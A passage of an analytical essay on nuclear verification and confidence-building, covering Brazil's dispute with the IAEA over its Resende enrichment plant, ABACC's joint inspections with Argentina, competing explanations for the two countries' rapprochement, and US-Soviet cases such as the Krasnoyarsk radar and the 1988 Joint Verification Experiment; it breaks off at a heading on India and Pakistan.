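Brazil and the IAEA argued over this access in 2004. Brazil was building a plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, to enrich fuel for its power stations. IAEA inspectors visited in April but could not see many of the centrifuge components. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, Brazil confined them to the plant's surroundings and to watching uranium arrive and leave, and offered tests on the uranium and the surrounding area. Brazilian officials claimed that their machines were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones and that a visual inspection would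 let competitors steal the design.

Brazil's argument was plausible. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes the disputed feature as a pair of magnetic bearings where other centrifuges have one. Brazil reportedly also worried that it would have only two hours to cover the machines before inspectors came in. But it may also have wanted to hide where its technology came from, since the navy had obtained centrifuge parts and blueprints from Europe while its programme was secret, and an experienced inspector might have recognised them.

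Critics worried more about the precedent than about Brazil. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, warned that the plant could fuel several nuclear weapons a year if Brazil configured it to do so, and that Iran could demand the same treatment. Inspectors who cannot see the centrifuges also find it harder to judge how much the plant could produce beyond its declared output.

In October 2004 Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves while keeping other components behind panels. The head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission said the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access". IAEA technicians checked the plant's design from 16 to 18 November, but the agency's spokeswoman said it was still assessing how to inspect the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. In an American embassy cable published by Scoop as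 *Brazil and the IAEA*, a Brazilian diplomat thought the press reports of approval sounded correct but knew of no formal reply. The IAEA then accepted the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Brazil apparently kept the right to cover the bearings in the first part of the plant, which opened on 6 May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

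This division was sensible because an operator who wanted to make weapon-grade uranium would have to connect the machines differently or add places to feed in and draw off gas, and inspectors could see either change in the pipes and valves. Seeing the bearings would reveal how to build a better centrifuge but would not help inspectors track the uranium. Permanent panels also dealt with the two-hour problem, since staff no longer had to cover anything before a surprise inspection. But the settlement left inspectors more dependent on Brazil's own figures for the capacity of each machine. Chipmakers would also want to hide their process recipes from inspectors.

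ABACC and the IAEA now train inspectors together on the procedures at Brazil's enrichment plants, according to ABACC's *Our Work*. In 2024, ABACC's inspectors first used a new method of sampling uranium hexafluoride in a routine inspection. In this method, small alumina pellets take up the gas, so the laboratory receives a solid that is safer to transport.

### Thirty years of inspections

ABACC carried out 113 inspections and 73 checks of plant designs in 1994, its first full year of regular work. The numbers for 2024, shown in the table, were similar.

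| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Enrichment plants among them | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Design checks | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days in plants | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Brazil has half as many facilities as Argentina but took more than twice as many inspector-days, mainly because the operators of the Angra 2 power station moved used fuel into dry storage between April and September. Inspectors had to be there almost continuously during the transfer. For 2025, ABACC reports 119 inspections, 75 facilities and 98 inspectors.

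It also reports 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards in 2025, up from 4,655 a year earlier. Most of the total is probably plutonium still in used reactor fuel, so the figure does not mean that the two countries could make thousands of bombs.

The Secretariat concluded that both countries had kept to the bilateral agreement in 2024. Its agency belongs to the two countries, so an outsider would want the IAEA's view too. But the IAEA publishes little about individual countries, because the Quadripartite Agreement forbids it to release even summarised safeguards information unless its board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

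The two agencies took time to learn to work together. The agreement requires them to avoid duplicating each other's work and to reach independent conclusions, which Marzo called conflicting aims. In 1996 he complained that five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a very small laboratory that held a few kilograms of uranium. The IAEA brought its own instruments from Vienna, and each agency put its own seal on the same container. He attributed the IAEA's reluctance to cooperate to its earlier difficulties with Euratom.

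ABACC and the IAEA now inspect plants jointly, and ABACC's inspectors coordinate the inspections. The two agencies share cameras, seals and measuring equipment, and they audit plants' books with software that ABACC developed. In 2024 they held 28 technical meetings, some of them with the national regulators. Sharing equipment saves money, but if someone tampered with a shared camera, both agencies could be deceived.

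### Plants that nobody declares

Accounting works best on material that a country has declared. If Brazil or Argentina built a secret enrichment plant and left its uranium out of the accounts, the balance at every declared plant could still come out right. A small centrifuge plant uses little electricity, as the Brazilian navy's did in the 1980s. Brazil could supply such a plant with uranium from its own mines before the full accounts began, without taking any from a declared plant.

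The IAEA knew about this problem from the start. In the early 1990s, while the IAEA was checking South Africa's first declaration, the South African government revealed that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. According to Marzo, the IAEA therefore examined the first Argentine and Brazilian inventories with great care and set no deadline for finishing.

Inspectors still have some ways of finding a secret plant. Workers or tools that move between a secret plant and a declared one can carry particles that reveal the secret one. The two countries' specialists also know each other's staff and projects well, which Marzo and colleagues counted as a strength, and someone might notice if good centrifuge engineers disappeared. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection at an undeclared place, but it must consult the country and ABACC and get their agreement before going in. If they refuse,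 its board can call for urgent access, though by then the operator would have had time to remove material.

The IAEA's main answer to this problem is the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement it introduced in 1997. A country that accepts it also reports on its uranium mines, its centrifuge manufacturing and its fuel-cycle research, including research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. By 2025 more than 140 countries had a protocol in force, but neither Argentina nor Brazil had signed one. For countries in their position, the IAEA concludes each year that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Where a protocol is in force, it can conclude that all nuclear material did.

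Brazil's objection to the protocol is mainly political. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy rejected any addition to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. Brazilian officials also argue that neighbours who inspect each other already provide more assurance than most countries do. Argentina has seemed more open to the protocol but reluctant to accept it without Brazil.

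Pressure on both countries to accept the protocol fell in 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, agreed on conditions for selling enrichment technology. A country without a protocol could qualify if it belonged to a regional accounting system that the IAEA's board had approved, and ABACC met that condition. Brazil is right that cross-border inspection is unusually strong at declared plants. But Argentine inspectors have no routine right to enter a Brazilian workshop that makes centrifuge parts, whereas the protocol would give the IAEA access to it.

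### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's navy still wants the nuclear-powered submarine that it began planning under the military government, and it is building a land-based prototype of the reactor at Iperó. Brazil has to make an arrangement with the IAEA before it can use the Quadripartite Agreement's exception for submarine fuel. Talks began in 2022, but by 2025 the two sides had not announced an agreement. No country had ever used the equivalent exception in the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement.

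In the accounts, uranium that goes to the navy for this purpose counts as a shipment, and uranium that comes back counts as a receipt. The accounts therefore still balance, even though nobody checks the fuel while the navy has it.

The amount at risk depends on how enriched the fuel is. If it were enriched to just under 20 per cent, Brazil would already have done more than nine-tenths of the separative work needed to reach weapon grade. The negotiators have to settle how inspectors can measure the fuel before it enters the reactor and after it comes out, whether they can seal it or watch it in between, and how soon normal safeguards resume if the navy takes it out early. The IAEA must do all this without learning classified details of the submarine. Panels helped at Resende because inspectors could still follow the uranium through the pipes, but they cannot follow it at sea, so they would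 depend on measurements made in port.

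## Why did the steps succeed?

In November 1985 Brazilian diplomats would not discuss even reciprocal visits in public. By the end of 1993 Argentine inspectors working for ABACC had checked the uranium in Brazil's formerly secret plants. Scholars and former officials have offered at least six explanations for the change. Some explain why neither country built a bomb, and others why each let the other into its plants. These are different questions, because a government can give up on weapons and still keep its plants closed.

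### Was there an arms race to stop?

In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Spektor (2015) divides scholars into two camps. In one camp, Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan think the two countries faced a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions frighten the other into taking more, even if neither wants a fight. Resende-Santos wrote that each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other's ambitions. Kupchan argues that Argentina sought better relations with Brazil because it was growing weaker. It had nearly gone to war with Chile in 1978, it lost to Britain in 1982, and its economy was declining.

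If they are right, the visits and inspections stopped a race that could have ended in two nuclear arsenals. There is some evidence for this view. Around 1978 both governments were working on enrichment, reprocessing and ballistic missiles, and the CIA thought both had strong incentives to build nuclear weapons, though it later reported that neither was building them.

Mallea and colleagues reject this account. They point out that officials were negotiating the first nuclear agreement in the years when fear should have been greatest. And when Brazil began building centrifuges in 1979, it didn't know that Argentina had started its own enrichment project the year before, so it can't have been reacting to that project.

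The witnesses in Rio disagreed about how much Argentina's 1978 announcement of a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza had worried Brazil. Luiz Felipe Lampreia said that it caused perhaps the greatest anxiety in the whole relationship. Castro Neves, the Brazilian diplomat who worked on energy, said that the anxiety passed quickly, because Brazilian technicians visited Ezeiza and Argentina's type of reactor made reprocessing an obvious choice. Oscar Camilión, then Argentina's ambassador in Brasília, had never heard a senior Brazilian official mention the plant. Lampreia replied that a Brazilian would hardly have shared that worry with Camilión.

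His reply is a reason to be cautious about the rest of the evidence, since diplomats who hid their fears would have revealed little of them in conversations with the other side. Brazil's internal papers are more useful. They show suspicion and some officers who wanted a bomb, but no government decision to build one out of fear of Argentina.

Former officials reached a similar conclusion at a 1998 workshop that Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, helped to host. *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle 1999) reports their view that the two countries' security concerns about each other were "never overriding". This support is only partly independent, because the workshop drew on the same small circle of diplomats and scholars as the other meetings.

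Argentina and Brazil competed for prestige and technology, and news of one side's progress made the other work harder. They were probably not racing to build a bomb. But Mallea and colleagues ask how Brazil would have reacted if it had thought Argentina could enrich uranium on an industrial scale, or if Argentina had made nuclear weapons part of its defence policy after the Falklands war. They found no clear answer. Brazil's officials were calm partly because Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu was small, but its size was less reassuring than they thought.

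### Generals and civilians

Etel Solingen, a political scientist, and others think the important breakthroughs came only after civilians replaced the generals. All three presidential tours of enrichment and reprocessing plants took place under civilian presidents, as did the treaties. Carasales thought nuclear decisions were easier to make when military thinking carried less weight, and that Argentina's officers had lost most of their prestige in the Falklands War.

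But two military governments signed the nuclear cooperation agreement of 1980, and Roberto Ornstein, who worked at Argentina's atomic energy commission, remembered strong resistance to it in both armies. He thought the two presidents could impose the agreement because both were military men. Spektor adds that General Figueiredo, who was leading Brazil back to civilian rule, used closer ties with Argentina to show his fellow officers that he meant to complete that transition.

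The generals' agreement let nobody into an unsafeguarded plant, and joint research is much easier to agree on than opening an enrichment hall. Civilian rule may have mattered more for the visits, because the new presidents had a reason the generals lacked for opening the plants. José Sarney had not won a popular election and depended on the armed forces' consent, so bringing Alfonsín to the navy's plant at Aramar helped him assert his authority at home.

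Mallea and colleagues call the return to democracy an important stimulant but not a precondition. That seems right for the start of cooperation, but we don't know whether generals would ever have accepted foreign inspectors, since none had to decide.

### Resentment of Washington, and help from it

Andrew Hurrell, a scholar of international relations, suggested that an American mission to Brazil in 1977 had helped to bring Argentina and Brazil together. President Carter had sent senior officials to press Brazil over its nuclear deal with West Germany. Lampreia believed the Americans were trying to use the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil to force Brazil into the NPT. Camilión surprised both his own government and Brazil's by telling a newspaper that Argentina saw no military purpose in the deal. Lampreia said that Warren Christopher, one of Carter's envoys, called the mission "the biggest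 mistake in my life" when he returned about eighteen years later as secretary of state to sign a nuclear cooperation agreement.

The clearest evidence for this comes from Admiral Castro Madero, who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission from 1976 to 1983. Ornstein, his friend since childhood, said the admiral expected American pressure to grow and other Western countries to follow. Castro Madero thought the only defence was to convince foreigners that neither Argentina nor Brazil had a military nuclear programme, and that this required the two countries to cooperate. He therefore pressed his government hard for the 1980 agreement.

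In *A construção da cooperação entre Argentina e Brasil na área nuclear (1985/1991)*, Januário (2017) argues that the two countries shared more than a grievance, since both saw themselves as developing nations that needed advanced technology and the freedom to pursue it without outside control. In her view, these ideas made cooperation possible, but she does not claim that they directly caused it.

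Shared resentment of inspection explains why Argentina and Brazil opposed the NPT together, but it does much less to explain why they let inspectors in. They had defended the same position since the 1960s without agreeing to inspect each other.

American policy also helped in more direct ways. After Congressman Findley proposed mutual inspection in 1977, American diplomats gradually came to support the idea, even if the two countries stayed outside the NPT. American specialists trained Argentines and Brazilians in nuclear accounting. Participants in the 1998 workshop thought this training was a key reason ABACC could begin inspecting so soon after its creation.

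They disagreed about export controls. In the early to mid-1980s American diplomats persuaded some suppliers not to sell important components for Ezeiza, which prevented Argentina from finishing the plant. This raised costs and made the programme harder to defend at home. But the controls also made both countries more determined to build their own equipment outside safeguards, and some participants suspected that the controls had made the two less likely to join the international rules.

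The timing suggests that pressure mattered more at the end than at the beginning. In the late 1980s Germany, France and Britain began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear plants, as the United States already did. Several participants also thought that Argentine and Brazilian officials had learned at the 1989 seminar in Montevideo that mutual inspection alone would not lift the restrictions. A year later Menem and Collor agreed to bring in the IAEA. There were also rewards. In 1990 Brazil sent two ministers to Washington to reassure Congress about its nuclear intentions, and the United States eventually approved a sale of supercomputers.

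Most workshop participants still thought that the United States had only limited direct influence. Some of the Americans there had made the policy, which gave the American side reason to claim more credit, while the Argentine and Brazilian diplomats had reason to give them less. Carasales also denied that outside pressure was decisive, noting that both countries had found other suppliers or made what they needed themselves, at some cost. He conceded that this became harder as money ran out.

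### Debt and shrinking budgets

Both countries had heavy foreign debts and high inflation in the 1980s. According to Spektor, their finance ministries believed the nuclear programmes were using up public money and scaring off foreign investors. Alfonsín's Radical Party had never liked nuclear power much. It thought Argentina did not need it and that earlier governments had been too generous to the atomic energy commission, and it cut the commission's funds.

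The rivalry had helped to protect these budgets. Carasales recalled that officials often justified new spending by the need to keep up with the neighbour. A finance minister who wanted to refuse such spending therefore stood to gain from better relations, since every friendly declaration weakened the case for it.

The two countries saved little money by sharing the work, though they could have hoped to save more. The 1980 agreement led to four industrial projects. Argentina lent Brazil uranium, and Brazil returned it with a little extra as interest. Brazil's state heavy-engineering company, Nuclep, made the base of the reactor vessel for Atucha II, an Argentine power station. But the method Argentina offered for purifying uranium did not suit Brazilian ore, and Furnas, the company that ran Brazil's nuclear power station, refused to test Argentine fuel tubes because nobody had consulted it.

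Poverty also doesn't explain why either country opened its plants. A government that is short of money can slow a secret programme without inviting its neighbour to look at it, and Brazil's navy kept building centrifuges during the worst of the crisis. Money probably mattered more around 1990, when Menem and Collor, who had each won office promising to control inflation, wanted foreign investment and trade.

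Some participants in the 1998 workshop thought that later events had proved this choice right. Trade between the two countries rose from about $1 billion in 1985 to nearly $15 billion in 1998. But in the same years the governments were also cutting tariffs and creating a common market, which would have increased trade whatever their nuclear policies.

### Trust between the presidents, and the man who died

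Mallea and colleagues believe that personal trust between Alfonsín and Sarney kept tense moments from becoming crises. Rubens Ricupero, Sarney's diplomatic adviser, called the friendship sincere and said Sarney felt solidarity with Alfonsín because the two had similar problems.

The same book gives a less warm account of the presidents' relationship. They had no common language and spoke only occasionally between meetings. Sarney used the relationship to look like a statesman and to gain authority over the armed forces, and he did not tell Alfonsín about Brazil's centrifuges until September 1987. Nicholas Wheeler, one of the editors, had proposed the meeting on which the book is based to study trust between governments, so his interest in the subject probably influenced the questions and the conclusions.

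Trust is difficult to test as an explanation because the main evidence of it is the cooperation itself. The change of presidents is a better test. Menem and Collor, who succeeded Alfonsín and Sarney, agreed on a common accounting system in November 1990, eight months after Collor took office. Friendship between Alfonsín and Sarney may have helped to open the plants, but Argentina and Brazil did not need it to reach a binding agreement.

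Relationships between officials lasted longer. Castro Madero got on well with his Brazilian counterpart, Hervásio de Carvalho, whom he already knew from the IAEA's board, and Ornstein thought this had helped the 1980 agreement. Spektor notes that scientists from the two countries had trained together in Europe and the United States and exchanged much information informally. These contacts probably made each side less afraid of the other, though no scientist had the authority to open a military plant to visitors.

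The witnesses also wondered what would have happened if Tancredo Neves had lived to govern Brazil in 1985. They thought he would have been more suspicious of Argentina than Sarney was and less interested in foreign affairs, so cooperation might have been slower and might not have gone as far.

There is evidence against them. Doyle reports that Neves and Alfonsín met in February 1985 and promised to revive nuclear cooperation and work towards inspecting each other's plants. His source is a trade newsletter from that March, before anyone knew that Neves would not take office.

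Neves's promise to accept inspections may not have meant much, because a president-elect can agree to them before consulting the navy. He would have faced the same agencies that rejected Argentina's draft in November 1985, so the declaration of Foz do Iguaçu would probably have looked much the same under him. The presidential visits are less certain, because Sarney was weak at home and needed successes abroad, and Neves might have needed them less.

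### The tied game

Ricupero said it had been "very difficult to persuade the recalcitrant sector", meaning Brazil's nuclear establishment, before Brazil announced in September 1987 that it could enrich uranium. After the announcement, he said, "it was as if we had tied the game", and the two countries could more easily freeze the situation.

He reasons that if two rivals stop when one is ahead, the other has agreed to stay behind, and its own officials will call the agreement a surrender. Rivals that stop when they are level lose nothing to each other. Limits that were unacceptable can therefore become acceptable a few years later, even if the rivals trust each other no more than before.

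The Brazilian foreign ministry's worry in 1985 about "relative parity" with Argentina supports him. Brazil opened Aramar to Alfonsín seven months after its announcement and accepted a common accounting system in 1990. On the Argentine side, Carasales similarly thought the time was right for cooperation because the two programmes had reached roughly the same level.

But Brazil had been enriching small amounts of uranium since 1982, so the 1987 announcement changed what the public knew without marking a sudden change in Brazil's technical position. Ricupero's "recalcitrant sector" consisted largely of people who ran the programme or knew about it, and they already knew that Brazil had centrifuges.

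Until September 1987, any inspection risked exposing Brazil's secret programme. Afterwards there was less to expose, and the navy could take public credit for its work and show it to a visiting president. This change may explain the timing just as well as parity does, and nothing Ricupero said rules it out.

Both countries continued enriching uranium, as the 1991 treaty allowed. Parity between them probably made the treaty easier to defend in Brazil, but the argument depends mainly on one adviser's memory and a few lines in the papers of 1985.

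### Did the order of the steps matter?

The political scientist Jacques Hymans wrote that the new nuclear arrangements were "more a symptom than a cause" of growing trust between Argentina and Brazil. Mallea and colleagues broadly agree, although they insist that the leaders could have chosen differently at several points.

The failed proposals support Hymans's argument. In September 1976 Castro Madero suggested a joint declaration to remove doubts about the two countries' nuclear ambitions, and Brazil turned him down. A year later Brazil also rejected Findley's plan for mutual inspection. The foreign ministries issued a communiqué in January 1977 calling for technical exchanges, but the two countries signed a nuclear agreement only after they had settled the dispute over the Itaipu dam. By 1990 their relationship had changed, and both governments had accepted a promise and an inspection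 system much like the ones Brazil had rejected.

Brazil's diplomats had argued about the order. Castro Neves recalled that the economic side of the foreign ministry wanted a nuclear agreement with Argentina first, because cooperation in a sensitive field would make the dam seem less important. The political side wanted to settle the dam first, and President Geisel agreed. The economic side may have been right, but nobody tried its plan.

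The visits had some effects of their own, since Alfonsín's invitation to Pilcaniyeu put Brazil under pressure to open Aramar in return. The permanent committee also kept officials meeting regularly while the presidents changed. Each step made the next seem a little less strange and made stopping the process harder to justify.

The Argentine-Brazilian case does not show that visits must come before inspections. Argentina had asked for mutual guarantees in 1985, two years before the first plant tour, and might well have gone straight to them if Brazil had agreed. Between 1985 and 1990 the presidents visited the plants, Brazil revealed its centrifuges, suppliers tightened their rules, the economic crisis continued and new presidents came to power. With only one pair of countries and so many developments, nobody can say with confidence which of them mattered most.

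### What might carry over to other rivals

Carasales thought other regions could learn from Argentina and Brazil but could not simply copy them, mainly because the two countries had been rivals, not enemies. They had long been at peace and had settled a bitter border dispute by arbitration. Mallea and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to countries that see each other as enemies.

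He also warned against trying to build confidence in the nuclear field alone. Alfonsín and Sarney were negotiating trade and economic integration at the same time and treated nuclear policy as one part of a wider settlement. He thought it "highly improbable" that nuclear confidence would develop when almost everything else pointed to conflict. But he allowed that modest nuclear cooperation might gradually improve security and so make it easier to work together on other matters.

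He advised that one country should open its programme first, on the understanding that the other would follow. Both had to sincerely want an agreement, because the process would fail if either was using it to put the other off its guard. He added that it would probably also fail if a country was reluctant to open particular plants. Yet in his own example, the talks continued even though Brazil refused to discuss visits in 1985 and never took Alfonsín to the shafts at Cachimbo or to its plutonium work. Early reluctance may therefore be a poor reason to give up, although the later treaty did have to cover all nuclear material.

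The table lists the conditions that seem to have helped Argentina and Brazil. A condition is "well supported" if several kinds of evidence indicate that it helped them. Even a well-supported condition may not be necessary for other rivals.

| Condition | Support | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side expected the other to attack or to build a bomb soon | Well supported | Internal papers and the accounts of officials from both countries agree, though some officers were more worried |
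| They had settled their worst political dispute | Well supported | At least four attempts at a nuclear agreement failed before the Itaipu settlement, and one succeeded seven months after it |
| They were cooperating on other matters too | Well supported | Economic integration began before the visits and gave both governments more to lose |
| Outsiders were pressing both of them, and both gained by reassuring outsiders | Well supported | Castro Madero and Brazil's foreign ministry gave this as a motive at different times |
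| Civilians governed both countries | Weakly supported as a condition for starting | Generals signed the 1980 agreement, but only civilians opened the plants |
| Their programmes were at about the same level | Weakly supported | The timing fits, but so does the end of Brazil's secrecy |
| Both were short of money for nuclear work | Weakly supported | This explains smaller programmes better than open plants |
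| Their leaders trusted each other personally | Weakly supported | A different pair of presidents agreed on the binding steps |
| Visits came before inspections | Weakly supported | The two countries tried only this order |

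## Have more hostile rivals taken similar steps?

Some enemies have tried steps like those Argentina and Brazil took as rivals, though Carasales doubted that enemies could copy them. In 1987 the Soviet Union let American congressmen into a secret radar station, and a year later each superpower measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear plants every January since 1992. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons scientists built a model storeroom for nuclear material near Beijing, shortly before a spying scandal ended their contacts.

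### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, so that neither country would feel safe enough to strike first. Large radars that warn of an attack can also help to guide a defence, so the treaty allowed new ones only along a country's borders, facing outward. Around 1979 the Soviet Union began to build a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. The Reagan administration called this a violation. Soviet officials replied that the radar would track satellites, a use the treaty allowed anywhere.

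The invitation to visit Krasnoyarsk grew out of private contacts. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental and arms control group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Cochran (1987), the physicist who negotiated the agreement, described it in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* as a demonstration of how to check a nuclear test ban from inside a country. In early September 1987 he went to Krasnoyarsk with another scientist, three Democratic congressmen and four congressional aides. No Westerner had been there before.

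The group spent four hours at the site and saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building. They took about 1,000 photographs and brought home concrete samples. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they thought the radar was shoddily built and at least two years from completion. They found no sign of the protection against nuclear blast that they would have expected at a missile defence station. They concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". A State Department spokesman welcomed the visit as a small step but said such tours were "no substitute for effective verification".

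The visitors may have been right that the construction was cheap, and that might show the radar would be useless in a nuclear war. But they were wrong about the treaty, whose test for a warning radar was where it stood and which way it faced. American officials knew both without a visit. Some Soviet officials also knew that the radar broke the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a note of 24 December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The note, published by George Washington University, adds that the Americans disputed the explanation about satellites. The congressmen's hosts gave them that explanation nine months later.

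The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1987, a month after the visit. In December it let an official American team examine and photograph parts of two other disputed radars, near Moscow and at Gomel. But it did not give up the Krasnoyarsk radar for another two years. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. A review of the treaty in Geneva that August ended in deadlock. The United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

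Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze also proposed turning the site into an international space centre, according to the American record of the conversation, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. That would have meant more visits by American experts, but the United States wanted the radar demolished, and visits would not have changed where it stood or which way it faced. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised President George H. W. Bush to dismantle it without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). That explanation is hard to accept in full, because Katayev's note shows that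 a party official had described the violation in writing almost three years earlier. Demolition began in the spring of 1990.

The threat to block further arms agreements probably did more to bring the radar down than the visit did, but the visit led to others. In 1989 Cochran's organisation took Americans to a laser site at Sary Shagan, a warship with nuclear-armed cruise missiles and a plutonium complex. The group concluded that the laser posed no danger to American satellites, contradicting an official American view. It may have been right, but the Krasnoyarsk group had also left with a reassuring answer.

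### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The other Soviet-American dispute concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit, but the United States had not ratified the treaty, and some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

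An explosion sends waves through the earth, and seismic stations thousands of kilometres away can record them. A seismologist first works out the magnitude of the waves, M, and then finds the explosive yield in kilotons, q, from

M = A + B · log q + a correction for the test site.

A and B come from past tests of known yield. The correction matters because the rock deep under the American test site in Nevada is unusually hot and weakens the seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so a Soviet test looks larger from a distance than an American one of the same yield. American scientists had seen the size of this effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the uncorrected Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

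In 1977 the scientists who advised the US Air Force on seismic monitoring accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any test. Tests near the limit therefore tended to look like violations, and from 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. Under the treaty, the two countries were to exchange the yields of some past tests, which would have shown the right correction. But they were to do so only after ratification, and doubts about measurement helped delay ratification.

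Even with the right correction, an estimate from one type of seismic wave was uncertain by a factor of two, so 95 per cent of estimates of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. That was possible but unlikely, because fewer than one in 40 tests of 300 kilotons would look as small as 150. A government that tested at 300 kilotons would run an equal risk that the test would look larger than 600.

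Seismologists could also narrow the range by combining different types of wave, because their random errors are independent. If Z methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z. The table applies this to a 150-kiloton test and adds the accuracy that the Reagan administration claimed for its preferred method.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range for 95 per cent of estimates |
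|---|---|---|
| One type of seismic wave | 2.0 | 75–300 kilotons |
| Two types combined | 1.6 | 94–240 kilotons |
| Three types combined | 1.5 | 100–225 kilotons |
| Cable beside the explosion | 1.3 | 115–195 kilotons |

The cable method, called CORRTEX, can be used only at the test site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second, and a formula based on earlier tests converts that speed into a yield. The result depends on details that only the host knows well, such as the type of rock and the exact position of the bomb. For a test of about 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable can change the estimate by about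 50 kilotons.

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try out their methods of measuring nuclear explosions on each other's tests. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that each side would visit the other's test site in January and later measure one or two explosions of between 100 and 150 kilotons there. The governments signed the detailed agreement for this Joint Verification Experiment at the Moscow summit in May 1988. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Visits came first, as they had in South America, but these visitors were planning where to put their instruments.

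The Nevada result was embarrassing for Washington. CORRTEX, the American cable system, gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the legal limit, while Soviet seismic stations put the test at 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Americans' preferred instrument showed they had cheated. The readings did not prove this, because a reading of 163 with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 is compatible with a yield as low as about 125 kilotons. But Washington had treated similar readings of Soviet tests as evidence of violations. After the second test, the White House still said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive, and that it hoped Moscow would now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

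Moscow did accept it, along with seismic methods. On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol to the treaty. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other country could bring its cables to the site and also record the test at seismic stations inside the testing country. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, and the treaty took effect in December, more than 16 years after Nixon signed it. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last test, on 24 October, so American teams never used their new rights there.

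The experiment helped the negotiators because both sides had tried the procedures. They had flown in equipment, worked around each other's security rules and compared results. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this cooperation made ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. The participants' later accounts are warm, like those of the retired South American diplomats, and come from a project that celebrates the cooperation.

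*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives a much more critical account, arguing that the dispute over measurement was largely spurious. It contends that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used the uncertainties to delay a complete ban. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only when the host announces a test in advance, so it cannot detect a secret one. Paine was not neutral, since he had been on the Krasnoyarsk trip as a Senate aide and later worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for a ban. But Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. A Pentagon official who had just left the government also wrote that some of his colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues.

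This criticism affects what other rivals can learn from the experiment. If van der Vink and Paine are right, the two governments could have solved the technical problem years earlier by exchanging test data, and the delay was mainly political. In that case, the experiment succeeded partly because it did not threaten either country's weapons programme. It still settled a real dispute between enemies and led to rights that neither country had before. Outsiders had less information because the American government refused to publish the yield of the Soviet test, although Soviet officials said they had no objection.

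### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

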